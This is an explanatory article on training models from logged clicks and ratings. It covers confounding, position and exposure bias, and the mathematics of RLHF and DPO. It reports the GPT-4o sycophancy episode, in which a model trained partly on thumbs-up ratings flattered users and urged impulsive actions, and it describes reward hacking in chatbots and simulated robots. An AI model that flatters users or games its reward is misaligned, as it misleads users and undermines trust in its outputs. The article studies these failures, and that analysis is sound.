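# Training models on clicks, ratings and other logged human responses, and how spurious correlates get rewarded

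## What is logged, and how models are trained on it

Many products that recommend, rank or write things use models trained on how users respond. A video site records what people watch, a chatbot records which answers get a thumbs-up, and engineers train models to get more of those responses. The data are plentiful and easy to collect because every use of the product adds to them. Training on them can go wrong in two ways. It can reward a feature that tends to appear alongside the response but doesn't cause it. It can also reward a feature that causes the response without providing the benefit that engineers took the response to indicate.

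In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and OpenAI added these ratings to the reward signals, which score the model's answers during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The new version reached all users on 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

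Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward was one of several changes. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case cannot isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows the steps by which a user's rating can affect a model's behaviour.

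A logged response is a recorded human reaction to something a system showed. The metric is a number that engineers compute from logged responses and train the model to raise, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. The target is what engineers want the metric to stand for, in this case how helpful ChatGPT is.

Feeds and chatbots collect and use training data in the same way. The system shows an item in some context, such as a post in the third slot or an answer to a question, and the user responds or doesn't. The product stores the context, the item and the response, and sometimes also the propensity, which is the probability that the system would show that item or that the user would notice it. Engineers turn these rows into training examples and fit a model. The model then decides what users see next, which determines what goes into the next log. The log contains no responses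 to items that nobody saw, and it seldom contains anything about whether the user was better off.

### Clicks, ratings and paid judgements

Some logged responses are implicit, meaning that they are by-products of using the product, such as clicks, purchases, watch time or continuing a chat for another turn. Others are explicit judgments that the user means to give, such as stars, votes and thumbs. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, explains why the difference matters for training. If a user gives one film five stars and another two, the log contains the user's opinion of both. Watching a video is only a weak sign of liking it, and it gives no information about the videos left unwatched, which include some the user would hate and some the system should recommend next.

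Implicit responses also include behaviour that people would not endorse. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, warned that optimising for how long users pause on a post amplifies trashy content that they can't help staring at, even if they would never share it.

Chatbots can be trained on many kinds of user signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, mention thumbs ratings, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message and whether the user returns the next day. They call all of these implicit, even the heart emoji on which they trained a model, but a heart is a deliberate verdict, so it counts as explicit here. Because asking users for feedback can be disruptive, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked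 for it in users' next messages in two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. Using the content of that feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved a model on short, human-designed questions but not on longer and more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also trains on follow-up messages. When the follow-up was unrelated to the model's answer, its method produced a training signal close to zero, as it should.

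In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of tuning chatbots, paid annotators follow written guidelines and typically compare two answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues fairly object that these annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. But their comparisons have one advantage over logs, because the same person judges both answers to the same prompt at the same time. Differences in prompt, reader or timing therefore can't explain why one answer won. In a log, an answer may have more votes simply because more people read it.

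### Two ways of training on responses

A ranker orders items that already exist. In the simplest scheme that Rendle describes, each item a user selected is a positive example and every other item in the catalogue is a weak negative, usually with less weight. Training fits a score $\hat{y}(c,i)$ for context $c$ and item $i$ so that $\sigma(\hat{y})$ approximates the probability of selection. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The system then sorts the items by score and shows the highest-scoring ones.

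Large feeds predict many responses at once and add them up:

$$s(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(u,i)$$

Here $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ responds to item $i$ with action $a$, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. The weights multiply these predictions, not the number of likes the post already has. In the weights that X (formerly Twitter) published in August 2026, a like counts 0.5 and an ordinary reply 5, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so a 10% chance of a like adds as much to a post's score as a 1% chance of a reply. Models learn the probabilities from the log, but people choose the weights, and any judgement about the target is made in that choice.

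A text generator writes new items, so training has to change what it is likely to write. The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. It begins with a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a second network that gives each output a score. The training data are pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of this preference is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means a win about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising

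$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so without the penalty the policy can come to produce text that raises the reward score without serving the target, which is called reward hacking.

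The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Suppose that some phrase lifts the reward score by 0.2 and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of an output with the phrase, against the same output without it, then rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about seven. The reason for the higher score plays no part in the formula.

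Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $\rho_\theta(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measure, on a log scale, how much likelier the policy makes an output than the reference model does. DPO then minimises

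$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Each training step makes the preferred output more likely and the other less likely, and the step is largest for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

In that paper the preferences come from human labellers, but the algebra doesn't require this. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, points out that a firm can use its records of how past titles or headlines performed, either by fitting a reward model to the outcomes or by sorting the items into better and worse pairs for DPO. If the response is yes-or-no, such as a thumbs-up, a firm can skip the pairs and train the reward model as a classifier that estimates the probability of that response. None of these losses has a term for why one item did better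 than another.

### Predicting a response and changing it

A model fitted to a log of responses $Y$ estimates $E[Y\mid\text{feature present}]$, the average response among items that have some feature. Getting a text generator to write better items requires a different quantity, $E[Y\mid do(\text{add the feature})]$, the average response if one added the feature and left everything else as it was. The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention.

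Loghmani gives the example of a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. In the firm's records, listings with "affordable" in the title might get more reservations, because cheap listings use the word and people book cheap listings. To use invented figures, suppose there are 1,000 cheap listings, which 30% of viewers book, and 1,000 expensive ones, which 10% book, regardless of their titles. The word appears in 800 of the cheap titles and 200 of the expensive ones. The average booking rate is then 26% among listings with the word and 14% among those without. But the average would be 20% whether every title included the word or none did, so the word has no effect on bookings despite the 12-point difference in the log.

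Price is the confounder in this example, a third factor that influences both an item's features and the response to it. The log is observational data, because nobody randomised what the system showed to whom. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions and compares their responses. If users are randomly assigned to see the title with or without the word, both groups see the same mix of cheap and expensive listings, and the comparison estimates the effect of the word alone. Loghmani calls randomised experiments the gold standard but adds that they are expensive and often infeasible, while the logs already exist.

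Rewarding a spurious correlate does more harm in a text generator than in a ranker. A ranker that promotes listings with "affordable" in the title promotes cheap listings, which people book because of the price. A generator can add the word to the title of a luxury riverside property without making the property any cheaper.

### Goodhart's law and the two failures

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it to control things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens to a measure that stands in for a goal:

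- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors in the measure, so the winners are worse than they look.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to unusual cases, where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: measure and goal go together, but acting on the measure does not move the goal.
- Adversarial: other people or systems, with goals of their own, exploit the measure.

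In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that over-optimising a measure can be either merely useless or harmful to the goal, depending on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They show that long tails favour harm.

The causal variant matters most for logged responses. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates it with someone who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical one. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimising against it then yields longer answers that are no better.

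Training on a log uses the learned score as a proxy for the metric, and the metric as a proxy for the target. Either proxy can fail. A spurious correlate, such as "affordable", is a feature that predicts the metric in the log but does not cause it, so adding it raises the score without changing the metric. A feature that causes the metric but not the target raises both the score and the metric without changing the target. For example, clickbait wording can get more people to click without making them happier with what they read.

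A restaurant owner who treats tips as a sign of how much people enjoyed their meal can run into both problems. Suppose the fish stew earns the best tips, but it is served only on Fridays, when diners are more generous, and would earn no more than any other dish on a Tuesday. The stew is then a spurious correlate. Now suppose the owner buys a card terminal that suggests a 25% tip, and tips go up although the food has not changed. The terminal is a cause of the metric but not of the target. Serving the stew on randomly chosen nights would expose the first problem. Switching the terminal's suggestion on and off at random would only confirm that it raises tips, so to catch the second problem the owner has to find out some other way whether people liked the food. OpenAI was in much the same position with GPT-4o. In an A/B test before the launch, users who tried the sycophantic model seemed to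 like it.

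## How a feature that causes nothing earns reward

In Loghmani's Airbnb example, a model trained on the firm's records learns to put "affordable" in titles, although the word brings in no bookings. The model uses the word more often when the word gets more credit from the log and when the KL penalty is weaker.

### How much credit the word gets

In the same mix of listings as before, half are cheap, and "affordable" appears in 80% of cheap titles and 20% of the others. Since the two groups are the same size, 80% of the listings with the word are cheap, against 20% of those without it. If being cheap adds only 2 bookings per 100 views, low prices bring the listings with the word an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 extra bookings per 100 views, and those without it 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The gap is 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 bookings, so a reward model given only titles will score a title 1.2 points higher for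 containing the word.

The gap vanishes when one compares listings of the same price. Averaging such comparisons over the whole catalogue is what statisticians call backdoor adjustment. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper, lists it among the standard ways of getting a causal effect out of observational data. Let $W$ be 1 if the title has the word and 0 if not, and let $C$ be 1 for cheap listings and 0 for the rest. Then

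$$E[Y\mid do(W=w)]=\sum_c E[Y\mid W=w,\,C=c]\;P(C=c)$$

The plain average in the log, $E[Y\mid W=w]$, has the same form but weights each price group by $P(C=c\mid W=w)$, its share among the listings with that wording. In the example, the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but the plain average uses 0.8 and 0.2 for titles with the word and 0.2 and 0.8 for titles without it. This difference in weights accounts for the entire 1.2. The adjustment works only if the log records every confounder, and some, such as a reader's mood, are much harder to record than price.

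A linear version shows what determines the size of the error. Suppose bookings follow

$$Y=a+\tau W+\gamma C+\varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is the word's own effect, $\gamma$ is the effect of being cheap, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, which has no correlation with $W$ or $C$. An analyst who ignores price and fits a straight line of $Y$ on $W$ gets the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(W,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(W)$. Substituting the equation for $Y$ gives

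$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}=\tau+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,C)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}$$

because $W$ has no covariance with the constant or with $\varepsilon$. The last term is the omitted-variable bias. It multiplies the effect of the factor that the analyst left out by the slope of that factor on the word. In the example the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the variance is 0.25, so the slope is 0.6 and the bias is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the analyst leaves out several factors, each adds a term of this kind.

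The bias can also be negative, and then training discourages wording that increases bookings. Suppose "river view" adds 0.5 bookings per 100 views, but hosts use it in the titles of 80% of expensive listings and 20% of cheap ones. If the bias from price is −1.2, the effect estimated from the log is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7.

A neural reward model takes the whole title as input, so it can infer the price from other words. This shifts the error to those words without removing it. If "penthouse" indicates that a flat is expensive, the model relies less on "affordable" as a clue to price, but it will now give lower scores to titles that contain "penthouse". Loghmani's equation for bookings has the same structure as the one above, with a flexible function of the text in place of $\tau W$, and Loghmani concludes that one has to adjust for price before learning the effect of the wording.

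### From a small credit to most of the titles

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Suppose the reference model uses a word in a share $p$ of titles, and the reward model adds $b$ points for the word whatever else the title contains. The share after training is

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

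With $p=0.1$, $b=1.2$ and $\beta=0.4$, the multiplier is $e^3$, or about 20, and the share of titles containing the word rises from 10% to about 69%. Bookings don't change, but the average reward score rises by 1.2 × 0.59, or about 0.7 points. An engineer watching the training curve would read this as 0.7 more bookings per 100 views.

A stronger penalty slows this down. At $\beta=1.2$ the word "affordable" reaches 23% of titles, and at $\beta=0.2$ it reaches 98%. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so raising $\beta$ to suppress "affordable" would suppress useful wording just as much. A phrase that really added 1.2 bookings would also go from 10% to 69% at $\beta=0.4$.

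Spurious correlates also compound, because their credits add inside the exponent. If two words each get 1.2 points, the odds of a title with both, against a title with neither, rise by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. Real training usually stops short of the exact optimum, and Loghmani measured milder growth than this in a model trained on forum votes.

### Why a held-out test does not reveal the error

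Engineers usually check a reward model on part of the log that they kept out of training. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it can't catch the error with "affordable", because hosts of cheap flats use the word in the held-out part too.

The test favours a model that wrongly gives the word "affordable" an effect. In the example, price differences give bookings per 100 views a variance of 1. A title-only model that attributes 1.2 bookings to the word removes 0.36 of that variance from its squared error, on both old and new listings. A title-only model that correctly gives the word no effect removes none of it, so it scores worse. Fokoué makes the general point that a learner minimising its error in a single environment will use a spurious feature because doing so lowers the error there.

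Loghmani encountered a version of this problem with headlines from Upworthy, a news site whose archive holds the click-through rates from its A/B tests. To imitate an ordinary log, Loghmani kept one randomly chosen headline from each test and trained language models to predict its click-through rate. The training penalized large weights. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, a penalty strength of 18,000 gave the lowest error on held-out log data, but 50,000 worked best for picking the winning headline in real A/B tests.

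This mismatch appeared across model sizes. At the better setting, the models' predictions also followed the site's monthly swings in clicks less closely, which suggests that the weaker penalty had let models learn both when a headline ran and how good it was. Loghmani concedes that this isn't certain, because a change of editors could have made the headlines better in some months. But a firm with only logged clicks would have chosen 18,000 and had no way of noticing the mismatch.

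### Robots with accurate reward models

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in learning from preferences. It used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues used each task's true reward function to label which of two recorded attempts was better, and then hid the function.

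They trained a small neural network on about 52,000 such comparisons to predict the labels, then trained robots by reinforcement learning with the network's score as the reward. As a baseline, they trained other robots directly on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
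|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The robots did very well by the learned reward, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. In Reacher, the robot trained on the learned reward averaged 45 points by that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward averaged about 3. By the true reward, the first robot did worse, scoring −43 to the second's −6.

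The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward in this task depends on the distance to the target and on how much force the arm uses. The reward model's inputs also included joint angles and joint speeds, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features because they have no effect on the true reward. In the recorded attempts, high speed correlated slightly with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. No recorded attempt involved very fast spinning. Once the robot could spin at any speed, the small weight multiplied by a huge speed outweighed everything else. Removing the distractors improved the robot's performance drastically, and performance worsened almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence against them.

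Feeding went wrong for another reason. The reward model learned to reward a lower value for the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance between them. The two measures decrease together as long as the spoon is in front of the face, where nearly all the recorded attempts took place. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Removing the distractors didn't help, because the spoon's position is a real cause of the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal failure rather than a causal one. A count of the failures Tien and colleagues report therefore overstates how often spurious correlates alone were the cause.

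Another of their experiments most closely resembles a log with a missing confounder. They hid the food in the Feeding task from the reward model, while the preferences still depended on whether the food reached the mouth. In these runs, robots succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% of the time when it could not. The reward model put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and some on irrelevant joint movements, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that could not observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the failures came from the effect of the missing information on the reward model.

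Test accuracy was a poor guide to how well the robots performed. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, two of the four kinds left accuracy the same or higher but made the robots perform much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the situations in the training data, using a KL divergence estimated by a second network. Performance fell further because the robot learned to exploit that estimate as well. The usual KL penalty on a chatbot instead compares the output probabilities of two known models, so this result is weak evidence about how well that penalty works.

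A formula generated the labels in all these experiments, and the networks were tiny by today's standards. But researchers still follow the same procedure of training on a learned reward and then scoring the result by something the reward model wasn't trained on.

### Benchmarks with a known wrong answer

Tien and colleagues had to work out afterwards which features had misled the reward model in their robot tasks. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks and deliberately included the misleading features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and goes calm when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, though the water would be just as calm if the agent stopped anywhere else. In others,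 during training, the goal is in one particular place or the key that the agent must fetch is usually yellow, but the pattern doesn't hold in the test.

Chen and colleagues found that the reward model learned the real goal in some runs and the misleading one in others, even when the method was the same. Average performance depended mostly on how often it learned the misleading goal. This is another reason not to rely on a single training run that looks fine.

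They also tried to reduce the problem by having people compare the recordings whose ranking would give the most information about the model's weights. Their method had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, though the difference was slight on two. They describe the statistical evidence, from five runs per method, as not particularly strong.

### What the theory proves about preference pairs

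Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes some confounders, such as how many people read the question. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, asked whether DPO on such pairs can still put weight on features that don't matter. They describe each answer by a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ and divide these into causal features, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious ones, which don't. The policy is log-linear:

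$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Each feature has a weight, and the probability of an answer grows exponentially with the weighted sum of its features. The DPO loss on a pair then becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the winner's features minus the loser's and $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model. This is logistic regression on $\Delta\phi$.

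To get an explicit solution, Moya and colleagues replace $\sigma(z)$ by the straight line $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, which is accurate to within 0.02 as long as $z$ lies between −1 and 1. Training then settles where

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

with $\mu$ the average of $\Delta\phi$ and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. They solve this for any number of features. With one causal feature, say accuracy, and one spurious feature, say length, the weight on length comes to

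$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{v_c\,m_s-k\,m_c}{v_c\,v_s-k^2}$$

Here $m_c$ and $m_s$ are the winners' average leads in accuracy and length, $v_c$ and $v_s$ are the average squared differences in each, and $k$ is the average product of the two differences. The denominator is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the term with $m_s$ mean spurious bias. If winners are longer than losers on average, training gives length a positive weight, even when length and accuracy are uncorrelated across pairs and $k$ is therefore zero. The term with $k$ is causal-spurious leakage. When length and accuracy are positively correlated across pairs, the regression does not fully separate their effects, and length gets some weight even if winners and losers are equally long on average. In that case the weight is negative, provided that winners are the more accurate answers. They prove that if either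 $m_s$ or $k$ is nonzero, the weight on length is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is nonzero unless the two terms cancel exactly.

Exact cancellation occurs in an important case, when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on accuracy, with weight $w$, and the policy's features include accuracy itself. For small differences, the winners' average leads are then $m_c=w\,v_c/2$ and $m_s=w\,k/2$, which make the formula's numerator zero. Longer answers win more often, yet training gives length no weight, just as comparing flats of the same price gave "affordable" no weight. With enough data, logistic regression separates the effects of the two features because both are among its inputs.

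So the theorem matters most when something prevents this. The model may lack a causal feature or measure it badly. Length then acts as a proxy for that feature, and the omitted-variable formula applies again. This is usually the case with logs of user responses, because the text of an answer seldom contains everything that led the user to click. Stopping training early can also leave weight on length, because the first step moves that weight in proportion to $m_s$, whatever its final value would have been.

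### Why more data does not help

The credit estimated for "affordable" might be 0.9 or 1.5 by chance in a log of a thousand listings. With ten million listings, it would be almost exactly 1.2, even though the correct value is still zero.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare the trained model with the best possible model for the conditions in which people will use it, and show that the shortfall is at most the sum of two parts. The estimation part comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift part is the gap that would remain if the sample were infinite. It contains no sample size at all, so more pairs from the same source leave it where it was. When the causal features behave as they did in training, the change in the training objective between the old conditions and the new ones is approximately

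$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\,\big(m_s^{\text{new}}-m_s^{\text{old}}\big)$$

If length correlates with winning as strongly as before, the weight a model wrongly puts on length does no harm. This offers some reassurance about models that only judge or rank answers under stable conditions, but a text generator changes the conditions itself. Once it has described most luxury flats as "affordable", for example, the word no longer has its old relation to price.

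The proof assumes bounded features and weights, small differences in score, and deployment data that vary only moderately more than the training data. It also assumes that changing only the spurious features leaves people's preferences the same. Moya and colleagues offer the theory as an explanation of sycophancy and needlessly long answers in today's chatbots. But if users press thumbs-up because an answer flatters them, flattery changes their preferences, so the last assumption fails and the theory does not cover the case. Flattery then affects the metric but not the target, and finding the true causes of a thumbs-up would not remove it.

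Moya and colleagues designed their language model test to satisfy the assumption. They wrote descriptions of pairs of hotels and used a formula to choose the better one from features such as price, distance and star rating. Other details, such as the size of the lobby and the age of the building, had no effect on the choice but were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. After DPO on 5,000 pairs, a model with about a billion parameters picked the better hotel 92% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. Its accuracy was 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when they reversed the correlation, so that the better hotels had the smaller lobbies. Few real logs would contain such a strong correlation, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much accuracy a deployed model would lose.

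In a similar test with a small neural network, they increased the training data in steps from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. With the correlation reversed, accuracy stayed near 25%, which is worse than guessing. It rose only after they added pairs of equally good options with randomly assigned winners, a remedy they call tie training.

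## Where the misleading correlations in logs come from

In their hotel test, Moya and colleagues chose which irrelevant details would correlate with quality. In a real log, such correlations come from how a product displays items and how people use it.

### Position on the page

People can click only on what they notice, and they notice the top of a list more than the bottom. The position-based click model expresses this as a product. For an item $d$ that appears at rank $k$ in answer to a query $q$,

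$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k)=\theta_k\;P(\text{relevant}\mid q,d)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the probability that the user notices whatever is at rank $k$. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) credits the underlying assumption to Richardson and extends it by letting $\theta_k$ vary with the query.

Suppose that readers of a news site notice every headline in the top slot and 60% of those in the second, and that 10% of the people who notice a headline click on it, whatever it says. The old ranker favoured headlines containing "revealed", so the word appears in 80% of top headlines and 20% of second ones. Readers then notice 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of headlines with the word and 68% of those without it, so the click rates are 9.2% and 6.8%. A model that ignores the slot will attribute the extra 2.4 clicks per 100 displays to the word, although the slot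 causes the whole difference.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result might have been better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students and had judges decide which was more relevant. When the upper result was more relevant, students clicked only the upper result 15 times and only the lower one once. When the lower result was more relevant, they still clicked only the upper result 10 times and only the lower one 7 times. These counts are rough because the swapped group had five students with usable recordings.

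Joachims and colleagues called this preference for the first link trust bias. It doesn't fit the position-based model, in which two results that people notice equally should differ in clicks only because of relevance. The model also doesn't account for the quality of an item's neighbours. When the researchers reversed Google's order, students clicked on links that were less relevant on average, presumably because the alternatives near the top were worse. Clicks were more informative when the researchers compared a clicked link only with the higher links the student had skipped. These comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time.

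Engineers can't get $\theta_k$ directly from an ordinary log, because a working ranker puts better items higher. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that, on a platform for casual work, the chance of a user saving a recommended listing as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between the first position and the sixteenth. Nobody had randomised the order, so the fall combines any effect of position with differences between the listings.

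Thumbtack, an online marketplace for plumbers, wedding planners and other professionals, separated the two by experiment. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, describes how the site picked one of eleven pairs of positions, mostly neighbours, in half of its searches and swapped the professionals in them. Let $c_{a\to b}$ be the rate at which customers contacted professionals whom the ranker had put at position $a$ and the site displayed at position $b$. Then, on average,

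$$\frac{c_{k\to k}+c_{k+1\to k}}{c_{k+1\to k+1}+c_{k\to k+1}}=\frac{\theta_k\,(R_k+R_{k+1})}{\theta_{k+1}\,(R_k+R_{k+1})}=\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{k+1}}$$

where $R_k$ is the average relevance of the professionals whom the ranker puts at $k$. The same two groups appear above and below the line, so their quality cancels. Multiplying the ratios for successive pairs gives the whole curve.

The curve fell steeply over the first few positions, but much less than Thumbtack had earlier estimated from unrandomised data. Thumbtack had been using those estimates to correct for position, so it had given professionals at the bottom too much credit for each contact and those at the top too little. The swaps reduced the share of visitors who contacted anyone by about 0.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

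A field experiment at the travel site Expedia led to a similar correction. *The Power of Rankings* put the average effect of position at $1.92, lower than other researchers had estimated without experiments. Position changed which hotels customers looked at, but not whether they bought once they had looked. This suggests that a hotel's bookings per display depend on where the site ranks it, but its bookings per click do not.

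### What the old system chose to show

In the simple training scheme that Rendle describes, every item that a user did not select counts as a weak negative. The scheme therefore treats a video that the old system never showed the same as one that the user saw and ignored, a problem called exposure bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) separates two forms of it. In overexposure, the system shows some items more often than others. In competition, some items tend to appear next to popular alternatives and others next to unpopular ones. A song that always appears beside hits will get fewer plays than an equally good song that appears beside unpopular ones.

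Exposure bias tends to favour items that are already popular, and preference training can strengthen this bias. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that recommend products and are trained by DPO on pairs such as a clicked and an unclicked item. After DPO, the models recommended the most popular groups of items more and the least popular groups less. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO amplifies spurious correlations. But some items are popular because people like them, and we can't tell from the shift alone how much of the popularity came from exposure.

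Their example of a confounder in time is the COVID-19 lockdowns, when demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together. A model might learn from this that people who buy masks want dumbbells, but the correlation would weaken when the lockdowns ended. Ordinary changes by weekday or month can confound a log in the same way.

Logs of recommendations also miss much of what people see. In an audit of a news service, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found that 11.29% of clicks went to articles on the reader's logged recommendation list for that day. Most clicks came through headlines, category pages, the home feed and links from other articles. A list based on what the service recommended to other readers that day would have matched 9.52% of clicks. So even when someone clicks a recommended article, the recommendation may not be the reason.

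The only way to learn how people respond to items the system would not have chosen is to show them those items. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that did this on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks, the app occasionally replaced one video in a recommended list with a random one, without telling users. The published data contain 1.19 million of these insertions, alongside 322 million ordinary recommendations to the same 27,285 people. The random videos came from a pool of 7,583, while the ordinary recommendations covered 32 million. Random exposure on this scale can test a recommender, but it does not directly measure responses to the other 99.98% of the catalogue.

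### Who chooses to respond

Even if a system showed everything to everyone, its log would leave out the opinions of people who didn't bother to respond. Statisticians say that ratings are missing not at random when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. If $Y$ is a person's opinion of an item and $p(Y)$ is the probability that someone with that opinion records it, the average in the log is

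$$E[Y\mid\text{rated}]=E[Y]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y,\,p(Y)\big)}{E[p(Y)]}$$

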